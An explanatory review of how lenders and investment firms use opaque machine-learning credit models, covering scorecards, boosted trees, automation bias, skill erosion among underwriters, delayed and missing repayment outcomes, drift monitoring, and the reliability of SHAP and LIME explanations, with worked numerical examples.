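# Opaque machine-learning models in credit and investment decisions, and the loss of human expertise to check them

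## How lenders and investment firms use machine learning, and where human judgement comes in

In credit underwriting, a lender decides whether to make a loan, for how much and at what price. For most of the history of banking, a person made this decision by reading the applicant's file and often by knowing the applicant. Lenders now leave much of the work to statistical models. Some of these models are built with machine learning, in which a computer, rather than a programmer, works out the rule linking facts about past borrowers to whether they repaid. Investment firms use the same methods to forecast prices and to choose what to buy or sell.

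The concern is that the reasoning of the newer models is hard to follow, while the people who used to make the decisions are retiring or losing practice and newer staff never learn the job. A bank in that position might make bad loans, or refuse good ones, for a long time before anybody noticed.

### Hard and soft information

A model can use only what someone has recorded. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, distinguish hard information, which people can write down as numbers and pass on without loss (income, payment history, the return on a share), from soft information, such as a loan officer's view that a shopkeeper is honest. Scoring honesty out of 5 does not make it hard information, because one officer's 3 may be another's 4. Officers also often don't know what a piece of soft information will be useful for until they face a decision months later, so nobody can design a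 form to collect it in advance. One person can therefore collect hard information and leave the decision to another person or a machine, but whoever collects soft information tends to make the decision too.

Firms have long turned soft information into hard information. Liberti and Petersen trace the practice to nineteenth-century American credit agencies, which gathered opinion and rumour from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and sold it as two ratings, one for a trader's wealth and one for ability and willingness to pay. A distant merchant could then give credit to a stranger without learning what the local lawyer had said. The lost detail does little harm unless the decision is used again, and lending decisions usually become data for later models.

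### One application, scored by points

The older kind of model is the scorecard. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes how lenders build one, in wording that dates from March 2007. The modeller starts with a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 whose accounts went well, 1,000 whose accounts went badly and about 750 who were rejected. "Badly" might mean 90 days or more behind on payments. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the modeller has to guess, using a procedure called reject inference, and the guess goes into the model.

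Next the modeller cuts hundreds of candidate facts down to a handful and uses each one to sort borrowers into groups, for example by how much of their credit limits they use. Each group gets a "weight of evidence", which is the natural logarithm of the share of good borrowers who fall in the group divided by the share of bad borrowers who do. If 20% of the good borrowers and 40% of the bad ones use more than four-fifths of their limits, the weight is ln(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69, and heavy use counts against an applicant. A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, then gives each fact a coefficient for how much it counts given the others. Multiplying each group's weight by its fact's coefficient and rescaling the result gives the group's points.

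An application now needs only addition. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built a scorecard with 16 variables from data on home-equity credit lines, and set the scale so that 500 points meant odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 points doubled the odds. Reading these as odds of repayment:

score = 500 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 50)

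An applicant with 500 points has an estimated probability of default of 1 in 51, or 2.0%. At 480 points, the odds against default halve to 25 to 1 and the probability of default rises to 3.8%. At 520 points, it falls to 1.0%. These figures hold only if the scale fits the lender's own customers, so lenders have to calibrate it. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart shows 1 bad account in 20 at a given score, but the bank is seeing 5 in 20, so the chart needs correcting.

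The lender then applies a cut-off, the score below which it refuses. Setting the cut-off is a business decision, because a lower one brings in more interest but also more losses. Suppose our applicant scored 480. A lender with a cut-off of 500 refuses, while one with a cut-off of 470 approves and sets a price. If the second lender expects to lose 60% of the balance when a borrower defaults, its expected loss is the 3.8% chance of default × 60%, or about 2.3% of the balance. The interest has to cover that as well as the cost of funds and staff. (The 60% comes from a separate model, because a credit score predicts whether people default and generally not how much the lender then loses.) Many lenders also have a person look at applications that score close to the cut-off.

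Lenders in the United States must give reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains how in *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application and give the principal reasons, though listing more than four is unlikely to help. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points on each scorecard factor with the average among people who only just passed. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. For example, if those who only just passed averaged 35 points for use of credit limits and the applicant got 12, the shortfall is 23. The lender must name the factors that actually affected the decision, even one like "age of automobile", which the applicant may not see as related to repayment.

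### The same application, with gradient-boosted trees

Machine learning changes how lenders calculate the probability from the data, but the data, the cut-off and the duty to give reasons stay the same.

A decision tree is a series of if-then splits. *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), a guide by the US non-profit research centre FinRegLab, gives an example simple enough for anyone to follow on paper. The first split is at a credit score of 700. Applicants above that score get the loan if they use less than 80% of their available credit. Applicants below it are refused if they have a past bankruptcy, and otherwise the decision again depends on how much of their available credit they use.

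A single decision tree makes crude predictions, so boosting combines many. The computer fits one tree, then fits a second to the first one's errors. Suppose the first tree gives everyone with a low credit score and heavy card use an 8% chance of default, but people in that group who have held the same job for ten years default much less often. The second tree can lower the estimate for them. A third tree is fitted to the errors that remain, and the process often continues for hundreds of rounds. The final estimate is a weighted sum of all the trees' outputs. XGBoost, a free software package, is the best-known version.

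Machine learning lets a lender catch combinations of facts that a scorecard misses unless an analyst thought to include them. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes gradient boosting as often the strongest machine-learning benchmark for credit risk, and logistic models as still the reference for regulators and industry. It also covers a newer type of model, the tabular foundation model, which is already trained on other data and which a lender can apply to its own loans without adjusting its parameters.

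With a model built from many decision trees, the lender can no longer find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points with an average, because there are no points. A person could read any single tree in a minute, but income may appear in two hundred of them, lowering the estimated risk in some and raising it in others depending on the applicant's other details. Lenders therefore use tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate which inputs drove a given output. They can also restrict the model beforehand. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, give the example of a rule that higher income must never raise the estimated risk, which an unrestricted XGBoost model may well break if the data point that way.

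### From signal to position

An investment model follows similar steps. A signal is a number for each security that may help predict its future return, such as its price change over the past year or the change in analysts' profit forecasts. The model combines many signals into a forecast, for example that a share will return 1% more than the market next month. Another calculation uses the forecasts to set positions, or how much of each security to hold. A textbook rule makes the holding proportional to the forecast return divided by the variance of the return, so if two unrelated shares have the same forecast and one swings twice as widely, the fund holds a quarter as much of it. The system then trims the positions to account for risk limits and trading costs, and sends the orders. People choose the signals, set the limits and can halt trading.

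Liberti and Petersen count quantitative trading among the businesses that grew because computers made hard information cheap to store and send. Even professional investors and finance professors did not know what shares had returned over the long run until researchers in Chicago began compiling a database of US share returns in the early 1960s. A trading model's results come in within days or months, much faster than a lending model's, but they are so noisy that it can be hard to tell a faulty model from bad luck.

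### Three sources of opacity

Opacity here means that the people responsible for a model cannot say why it gave a particular output. It can arise in three ways, each with its own remedy.

The first source of opacity is secrecy. Lenders often buy their scoring tools, and Bednarz and Przhedetsky (2023), in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It*, explain that trade-secret law can leave the buyer unable to see the code and dependent on the supplier's description of it. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, discloses that payment history makes up 35% of the score and amounts owed 30%, but not what it treats as good or bad within those categories. A secret model may be quite simple, and a contract or a law could require the supplier to reveal how it works.

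A model can also be opaque because staff lack the training to understand it, even when everything about it is on file. A credit department in which nobody has studied statistics may be unable to understand even a plain 16-variable scorecard. Hiring and teaching would fix that. The FDIC also warns that when a bank's modeller leaves after documenting the work poorly, the successor has "little to reference".

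Machine-learning models remain complex even for people with full access and good training. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso observe that even the developers of a machine-learning credit model may struggle to explain how it reached a specific decision. The remedies are explanation tools or a simpler model, though a simpler model may be less accurate.

### Two kinds of expertise

Arguments about keeping human expertise often confuse credit expertise with model expertise, which a bank can lose separately. Credit expertise is the ability to judge a borrower or a loan file without the model, and it comes from practice. Model expertise is knowledge of how a particular model was built, what data it uses and where it fails. An employee may have only one of the two, such as an experienced loan officer who has never seen a regression or a data scientist who has never met a borrower.

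Credit expertise and model expertise both enter at the design stage. When Bücker and colleagues built their scorecard, an automatic procedure grouped borrowers by the number of months since they last fell behind. The rules of the exercise required default rates to rise or fall steadily across the groups. They did not, so the analysts merged two groups by hand. Credit expertise helps to judge whether such an irregularity is real or a quirk of the sample. Model expertise lets someone know, five years later, that the merger took place. Bücker and colleagues value the chance to check plausibility after every step, but add that manual adjustment itself becomes a source of error when there are many variables. They trained their boosted-tree challenger models directly on the raw data, without these intermediate checks.

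For validation, the independent check on whether a model works, the FDIC asks for both technical skill and "considerable subjective business judgment". In its example, a model built in prosperous years may fail in a recession, partly because people short of money pay their secured debts first and their credit-card lender last. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a change that makes old data a poor guide to new cases. Someone who has collected debts in a recession could anticipate this change, which data from the good years would not show.

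Reviewing individual cases mostly requires credit expertise. An underwriter reviews applications that score near the cut-off and sometimes overrides the model's recommendation. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) distinguishes overrides based on information the model didn't have, on a special bank policy, and on the underwriter's intuition. People with model expertise have an advantage with the first kind because they know what information the model used. The FDIC is wary of large numbers of overrides because it considers them equivalent to having no cut-off.

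Finally, human judgement is a fallback. If the system goes down or the bank withdraws a faulty model, people have to decide applications by hand or the bank has to stop lending. The bank would need many people with credit expertise at short notice, and they may not have used that expertise for years. By 2007 the FDIC already described judgemental underwriting as less popular than it had been, and used mainly where a portfolio was very small or a bank could not or would not pay for an automated system.

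### The concern as a chain of claims

The concern is about unintended outcomes, meaning decisions or patterns of decisions that the firm did not want and would have corrected had it known about them. It rests on four claims.

1. The models are opaque to the people responsible for them.
2. Expertise is declining, whether because skilled staff leave, because their skills fade, or because newcomers never acquire them (together, skill erosion).
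3. People with expertise catch errors that others miss.
4. Without such people, faults last longer and cost more.

Evidence could refute any one of these claims without refuting the others. If the third is false, a bank can lose all its old loan officers and be no worse at spotting a faulty model. The third and fourth may also be true of one kind of expertise but not the other, which would change what a bank should preserve.

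The opposing view is that models decide better than people do, and that a firm can monitor outcomes without understanding each decision. The FDIC, which is cautious about models, considers well-designed ones "usually more reliable than subjective or judgmental methods". Human judgement was never transparent either. A loan officer may be unable to say why an applicant felt wrong, and Brookings' *Credit denial in the age of AI* notes that lending on personal relationships sometimes discriminated against racial and ethnic minorities. A bank can compare predicted and actual defaults in each score band, and check whether this year's applicants still resemble the people in the original sample. Neither check requires anyone to trace the decision trees inside the model. On this view, firms no longer need the skills that have been lost.

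Much depends on how well lenders can monitor their models. A FICO score predicts serious delinquency over the following 24 months, so it takes two years to compare the predictions fully with what happened, although early arrears and a second model run alongside the first give some warning. Applicants whom a model wrongly refuses never appear in the default figures.

Different kinds of evidence support different claims. Theory can show when losing expertise would matter, but not how common those conditions are. Technical tests measure how models and explanation tools behave on known data. Experiments can isolate what a person adds to a model, but the participants usually have little at stake. Loan records involve real money but rarely show who noticed which problems. Workplace case studies do show this, but only for a few firms at a time. Investigations of failures show how particular faults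 were discovered, but necessarily omit undiscovered ones. Surveys record what firms report about themselves. Supervisory and legal documents set out what firms must do, though actual practice may differ.

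## Theory: why lost expertise makes an opaque model harder to correct

The oldest version of the argument comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an engineering paper about the people who supervise automated process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents.

### The operator left with the hard cases

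A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator does whatever the designer couldn't automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Both jobs require skills that operators acquire by running the plant themselves, which they no longer do.

Bainbridge gives two reasons why the skills fade. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often. They also develop knowledge of how a plant behaves only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators, who still have the old skills, but their successors never learned them. A firm could therefore automate, see no harm for a decade, and lose its ability to step in when one generation retires.

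Watching the system is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can't keep watching something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The firm also installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, using more factors than a person can follow, so Bainbridge calls asking the operator to check it "an impossible task".

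Opacity makes the loss of expertise worse, because an operator who disagrees with the computer needs to retrace its steps to find where the disagreement starts. Bainbridge concludes that the computer must use a method the operator can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. This is an early argument for what lenders now call interpretable models, since an underwriter can't retrace the steps of a model built from hundreds of boosted trees.

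Not all of this applies to lending. Much of Bainbridge's argument is about time pressure, but an underwriter has hours to decide, while a pilot has seconds. Bainbridge grants that people who aren't rushed "can be impressive problem solvers". A lender can also stop making a type of loan while it investigates, but a pilot can't shut down an aircraft in flight. On the other hand, a plant operator soon sees whether an adjustment worked, while an underwriter may wait more than a year to see whether a lending decision did, so credit expertise should take longer to build and rebuild.

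Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not measure how fast judgement fades. Some evidence now comes from medicine. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) cites a study at several hospitals in which doctors found fewer precancerous growths in unaided colonoscopies after some months of routinely using AI. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop.

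### Skilled people who don't use their skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated recommendation, even when better available information contradicts it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a bad recommendation. For example, an underwriter follows a recommendation to approve a loan although a bank statement in the file shows that the applicant's salary has stopped. In an error of omission, the underwriter doesn't look for a problem because the system hasn't flagged one.

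*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who don't consult contrary evidence within easy reach from people who know about it and follow the system anyway. More time per file might help the first group, but it would do little for the second, because they have already seen the contrary evidence, for example in a bank statement.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that experts as well as novices show automation bias, and that training and instructions did not prevent it. This counts against the simple claim that experts catch errors. A bank could keep all its experienced underwriters and still have nobody who checks the model's output. But Romeo and Conti report that experience may reduce over-reliance, and that people trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. Opacity and lost expertise both make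 verification harder, so they should make the bias worse.

### Why a better AI can mean less effort

Inattention can also be a rational response to how a firm divides the work. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modelled this in 2020, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel".

In the model, an organisation chooses whether an employee or an AI has the final say. The employee can find out which option is better, but only by making an effort that they would rather avoid and that the organisation can't order. The employee's preferences differ somewhat from the organisation's, while the AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants. The employee has more reason to make the effort if they have the final say. An organisation that needs the effort is therefore more willing to leave the decision to the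 employee, even though it prefers the AI's choices. It may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or even choose a biased one.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an AI finds the right answer for a share *a* of applications and passes the rest to a loan officer. The officer chooses an effort *e*, which is also the officer's chance of finding the right answer. Effort costs the officer e²/2, and finding an answer that the bank uses is worth 0.8. The officer therefore maximises

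0.8 × (1 − a) × e − e²/2

and the best choice is e = 0.8 × (1 − a).

| Share the AI gets right (a) | Officer's effort (e) | Share right overall, a + (1 − a)e |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 80% |
| 40% | 0.48 | 69% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 91% |

The bank is worse off with the mediocre AI than with no AI, and better off with the excellent one. With the excellent AI, though, the officer almost stops trying, which becomes a problem if the AI develops a fault.

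The result assumes that the officer cares only about personal payoff, and professional pride would weaken it. In the simplified version, the AI also gives no answer when it can't resolve a case, whereas a faulty credit model still produces a score, so the officer may not know that effort is needed. Finally, the result describes a loss of effort, which a bank can reverse by changing incentives, rather than a loss of skill, which takes years to rebuild.

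Paying reviewers for accuracy is an obvious remedy, but it gets more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends a 2025 result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and a reviewer catches a fraction *q* of its errors, the final accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q). When *p* is tiny, catching more errors barely changes the accuracy, and therefore the reviewer's pay. With a fixed reward per correct answer, the pay needed for a given level of effort rises in proportion to 1/p. Cutting the AI's error rate from 5% to 0.5% makes the same vigilance about ten times as expensive. More sophisticated payment formulas slow this growth, but Yin and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on observed accuracy can stop it.

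Their solution is to plant cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and pay a bonus for catching them. The incentive then depends on how many cases the firm plants, not on how often the AI errs. Bainbridge advised against raising a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Lenders also have trouble knowing the right answer. One default doesn't prove that an approval was wrong, since some good risks default too. A lender could plant data-entry errors, but the reviewers might then get good at finding those and little else.

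Money may not be enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and that even motivated reviewers can check only a limited number of cases.

### Late and missing outcomes

Lenders need attentive experts more when bad results are slow to expose a model's faults. In consumer credit, outcomes can take 12 to 36 months to appear, according to Solozobov (2026) in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*.

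Delay alone does limited damage. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that if which outcomes the lender sees, and when, depend on neither the model nor the outcomes, the lender gets an accurate but outdated picture. But with refusals, the model determines whose outcomes are missing, and waiting longer doesn't supply them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

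Lenders rarely find out how large the gap is, because they would have to lend to people they would normally refuse. Monedo, an online lender, did so in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compared 39,579 small loans that the firm had approved in the usual way with 1,967 that it had approved at random. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 39% of the ordinary loans and 66% of the random ones.

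A lender that tests a model only on the people it accepted will therefore tend to overestimate the model. One common measure of a credit model is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Monedo's standard model scored about 0.80 on the random loans, and estimates based only on accepted borrowers were typically off by 0.12. A method that also used the refused applications, with estimated outcomes, cut the error to 0.01. Using estimated outcomes to train a better model helped much less. Of nine methods that Kozodoi and colleagues tried, only four ranked above ignoring the refused applicants. These were very risky loans, and the firm historically accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants, so it was missing more outcomes than a lender that accepts nearly everyone.

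Human overrides can add to the problem. If an underwriter refuses an applicant because of a fact that isn't in the data, such as a court judgment, analysts can't explain from the data alone why the applicant's repayment outcome is missing. A bank that wants both overrides and reliable statistics has to record the reasons for the overrides.

Missing outcomes also make it hard to decide whether to trust the machine or the human. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a supervisor who finds out whether a machine was right only if they act, just as a lender finds out whether a borrower will repay only by making the loan. Under some conditions, the supervisor never settles whether the machine's judgment is better than their own, and keeps overruling it from time to time. Under others, the supervisor may wrongly conclude that the machine is better, and more experience doesn't necessarily correct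 the mistake.

### How long a fault can stay hidden

An illustrative example shows what this means in months. A lender makes 500 car loans a month to self-employed people, and normally 4% of them default, or 20 loans. A fault raises the rate to 5%, or 25 loans. Chance alone moves the monthly count by a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4

so 25 defaults look like ordinary bad luck. Over *n* months of lending, the excess grows in proportion to *n* but the noise only in proportion to √n:

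excess in standard deviations = 5n ÷ (4.4 × √n) ≈ 1.14 × √n

A common threshold for taking a result seriously is two standard deviations. Three months of loans fall just short of this, and four months exceed it. If outcomes take 12 months, the fourth month's results arrive about 16 months after the fault began. By then the lender has made 8,000 loans with the faulty model, and about 80 more of them will default than expected.

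Even this estimate is optimistic. The observed number of defaults varies around the true 5% rate, so four months of loans have only about a 60% chance of crossing the threshold. For a 90% chance, the lender needs about nine months of loans, or 21 months in all. A lender that watches 50 such segments should also expect about one false alarm each time it checks. Tracking early missed payments would shorten the wait. With ten times as many loans, a single month's lending would give a clear signal, but the lender would still have to wait a year to see which loans defaulted.

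Suppose the fault is that the system sometimes treats a business's yearly turnover as its owner's income. Each month it approves 25 people it should have refused, and 24% of them default, which accounts for the five extra defaults. An underwriter who reads 20 approved files a week has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these bad files within three weeks. The error is easy to spot if, for example, the file lists a hairdresser's income as $300,000. Even if the underwriter recognised only one in four of the bad files, it would take about twelve weeks to have a 95% chance of catching one, which is still far less than 16 months.

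The example favours the expert, because this fault is visible in the file. If borrowers who look the same as before have started to default more often, their files will still look normal. An automatic check on reported incomes might also have caught the turnover error.

Investment firms have a similar problem with noise. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average yearly return above cash, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. The usual statistic for whether the average differs from zero is

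t = Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy that earns 10% a year above cash, with an annual standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most funds would be pleased with. Distinguishing it from a worthless strategy at t = 2 takes about four years of returns, and even then the strategy has only about an even chance of reaching that threshold. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, it takes 16 years. Using daily returns doesn't help, because the precision of the average return depends on how many years the record covers.

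An investment firm has one advantage over a lender because it can see what happened to the shares it didn't buy. Its staff can also inspect its positions. If the data show a two-for-one share split as a 50% fall in price, a trader may notice the odd order the same day. But a trader trying to judge whether a signal has stopped working must rely on the same noisy returns as everyone else.

### When losing expertise would do little harm

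One objection is that an expert can catch a model's errors only where the expert doesn't make the same ones. A loan officer and a model that both rely on the same forged payslip will make the same mistake. Even where their errors differ, the officer can make the bank's decisions worse overall. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and an officer disagrees with 20 of those 50 but also with 95 of the 950 correct ones. If the officer overrides the model whenever they disagree, the officer corrects 20 errors but adds 95, which raises the total from 50 to 125.

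The same officer could still be good at finding faults. Disagreements are four times as frequent where the model is wrong (40% against 10%), and if most of those 20 cases are self-employed applicants, the bank knows which applications to check. The objection would apply to this use of expertise only if officers disagreed no more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. That could happen over time. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which people working with an AI could lose, without noticing, the knowledge that the AI lacked. A bank might then lose the benefit of a second opinion even if it kept its officers.

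Another objection is that monitoring and simpler backup models can replace human expertise. But until a lender learns whether borrowers repaid, monitoring can catch only faults that show up in the applications or the scores. Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express describe this limit in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025). The data can change because different people apply, or because the same kinds of people start to repay differently, as happened to some lenders in the pandemic. Without repayment outcomes, a lender can detect only changes that involve the applicants' details.

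Solozobov tested this by adding artificial faults to data on 1.37 million loans from the US online lender LendingClub. When the applicants' details changed, an index of how far the data had moved rose by up to 1.84; many firms treat 0.2 as an alarm. When only the link between those details and default changed, none of the four monitors moved. The monitors don't use outcomes, so this result was inevitable and isn't evidence of how common such changes are. To get around this limit, some software estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that these estimates are typically too high when the link has changed.

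*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating a model's accuracy on new cases without knowing their outcomes requires an assumption about how the world has changed. Experts need such an assumption too. An underwriter who has worked through a recession can supply one, but it may be wrong for the new cases.

A backup model helps if it makes different errors from the main model. If both were trained on the same accepted borrowers, both lack data on refused applicants, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that a checker with the same weaknesses as the system it checks creates false confidence. Approving a few applicants at random would provide the missing data, but some of those loans would go bad.

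Someone also has to interpret the alarms that monitoring raises. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test for change was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. Telling harmful changes from harmless ones takes expertise in the model, so monitoring is a better substitute for reading files than for understanding the model.

A final objection is that keeping skills a firm seldom uses costs money. In the car-loan example, suppose the lender loses $6,000 on each default. Finding the fault after one month instead of 16 prevents about 75 defaults and saves $450,000. If such a fault occurs once in five years, the saving averages $90,000 a year. Having someone read 20 files a week might take ten hours and cost $30,000 a year, while a full-time underwriter might cost $120,000. The weekly reading is then worth paying for if it is enough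 to maintain the skill, but a full-time underwriter is not. If the fault occurs once in twenty years, the saving falls to $22,500 a year and neither is worth paying for. The objection is also stronger if the lender can cheaply stop lending while it investigates, or can hire experienced people when it needs them.

Bainbridge accepted that practice costs money, and suggested short periods of manual control in each shift or, failing that, simulators. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice on the job. A lender can build a cheap simulator from old loan files. An underwriter could judge fifty in a week and see at once which borrowers repaid, instead of waiting a year. The files would have to include some loans that the current model would refuse. Even then, they can't prepare underwriters for a kind of failure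 that hasn't happened yet.

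## Tests of the models and of the tools that explain them

The claim about opacity is the easiest of the four to test on a computer. A researcher can score the same applicant thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, and compare the scores. Much of this work tests explanation tools, because lenders depend on them to explain refusals based on boosted trees or a neural network (a model that passes the data through layers of weighted sums).

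### How SHAP divides up an estimate

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's estimated risk and a baseline.

Suppose a model uses two inputs. Input A is heavy use of credit limits and input B is a recent missed payment.

| What the model knows about the applicant | Estimated risk of default |
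|---|---|
| Neither A nor B (the baseline) | 5% |
| A only | 8% |
| B only | 7% |
| Both A and B | 16% |

SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each input's effect. Adding A first raises the risk by 3 points, from 5% to 8%. Adding A after B raises it by 9 points, from 7% to 16%. SHAP therefore credits A with the average, 6 points. B raises the risk by 2 points when added first and by 8 when added after A, so it gets 5 points. Together, the two credits equal the 11-point rise from 5% to 16%.

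Separately, though, A and B add only 3 + 2 = 5 points. The other 6 come from the combination, and SHAP splits them equally between A and B without showing the split. A model in which A always added 6 points and B always added 5 would get the same explanation.

The difference matters to an applicant if the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. Going by the explanation, clearing up the missed payment would leave the risk at 11%, which is still too high, but it would actually fall to 8%. The difference also matters to an underwriter, because if a model wrongly treats two harmless facts as dangerous together, the explanation will show them as two ordinary risk factors. Some versions of SHAP report interactions separately, but a model with 652 inputs has 212,226 pairs of inputs.

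A real model needs a value for every input, so SHAP can't leave one out. It replaces the input with values from a sample of other people and averages the results. The explanation therefore depends on who is in the sample. The number of combinations of inputs also doubles with each added input, so the software usually tries only some of them. A faster version for decision trees avoids sampling the combinations, but its answers still depend on the values it uses as replacements.

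### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, scores them with the model, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving the closest copies the most weight. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. This works well if the model is nearly linear around the applicant. Scores from boosted trees jump at each split, so the formula can show a gradual change that the model doesn't have.

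A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval, such as "without the missed payment, your estimated risk would be 8%". It avoids dividing responsibility for the rejection among the model's inputs, but there are usually many such changes, and some are impossible, like having opened an account ten years earlier. A change that improves one input can also worsen another, as when an applicant pays off a credit card with a personal loan.

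### Testing the tools on credit-card applicants

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues at FinRegLab and Stanford tested such tools using credit-bureau records of Americans who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They built a logistic regression and a small neural network on 44 inputs, and a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network on 652. They then took 3,000 people whose chance of default the boosted-tree model put above 10%, treated them as refused, and had five companies and four open-source tools identify the four inputs that did most to cause each refusal.

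Nobody knew the correct explanations, so the researchers checked the tools' explanations indirectly. In one check, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four inputs named in the explanation. If those inputs really explained the refusal, the model should refuse the second applicant as well.

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression |
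|---|---|---|
| SHAP, taking the inputs that raised the risk most | 4% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% |
| At random | 33% | 27% |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than picking inputs at random. SHAP's success depended on how people used it. Some tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their contribution, so an input in the applicant's favour could count as a reason for refusal. In the worst of these cases, the model approved 24% of the lookalikes.

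In another check, the researchers improved the four inputs each tool had identified and measured how far the estimated risk fell. On the complex models, improving the inputs identified by the best tool brought only 15% of the refused applicants below the 10% cut-off, compared with 2% for random inputs. The models use 652 inputs, so no four of them affect the estimate much. A late mortgage payment may also appear in separate inputs for being 30, 60 and 90 days behind, and changing one does not change the others.

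The good tools also differed in the details. Two tools that used the better form of SHAP typically had 1.8 of their four named inputs in common on the complex models, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. For pairs of LIME tools, the figures were 0.3 and 1.1. When Blattner and colleagues sorted the inputs into 14 broad types, such as credit limits or severe delinquency, the overlap between the better SHAP tools on the complex models rose to about 2.3.

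These results suggest that a complex credit model is not simply a black box, since a suitable tool can point to the right part of an applicant's record. But an unsuitable tool produces a list that looks just as plausible, and telling the two apart requires a check like the lookalike test, which takes model expertise to run. The test compared the tools only with each other and with simple benchmarks, such as random inputs, so a good result doesn't prove that a tool found the true reasons.

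### Explanations that change from one run to the next

Because SHAP relies on samples, it can produce different explanations of the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and applicant, each time with a new comparison sample of 100 people. In their opening example, a neural network rejects a loan application from an applicant named Alice. On one run, the top three reasons were the amount she asked for, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. On another, they were her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

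In a set of about 1,000 German loans, the leading reason stayed in first place in about 96% of runs. In a set of 45,000 borrowers, it did so in only 70%, and two runs disagreed about the leading reason 43% of the time. These figures are for one type of neural network, which was less stable than the other models in the study. The estimated contributions hardly changed in size, but several were nearly equal, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

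Such near-ties make little difference to someone studying a whole loan portfolio, but they matter more for a refusal letter with room for only a few reasons. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations were often unstable even when the model was very sure of its prediction. A common shortcut, which replaces the comparison sample with a few typical applicants, made the explanations much steadier, so an analyst who checked only for stability would have preferred it. But the shortcut also often changed the top three reasons from those SHAP produced with the full training data.

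Lenders also retrain their models from time to time, which can change the explanations again. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 credit-card accounts from Taiwan, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. Across all the accounts, the credit limit was the most important input in 96 of the models and second in the other four. Rankings in the middle of the list varied much more, with one input taking 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st.

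*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that retraining with a new random seed changed the most important input in 68% of 77 public data sets. It also proves that when inputs move together, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete at once. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so one trained model may rely mainly on income and the next on the ratio. The main reason given in a refusal letter would then depend on the random seed. The results from Taiwan may look better because the credit limit had no close substitute in the data.

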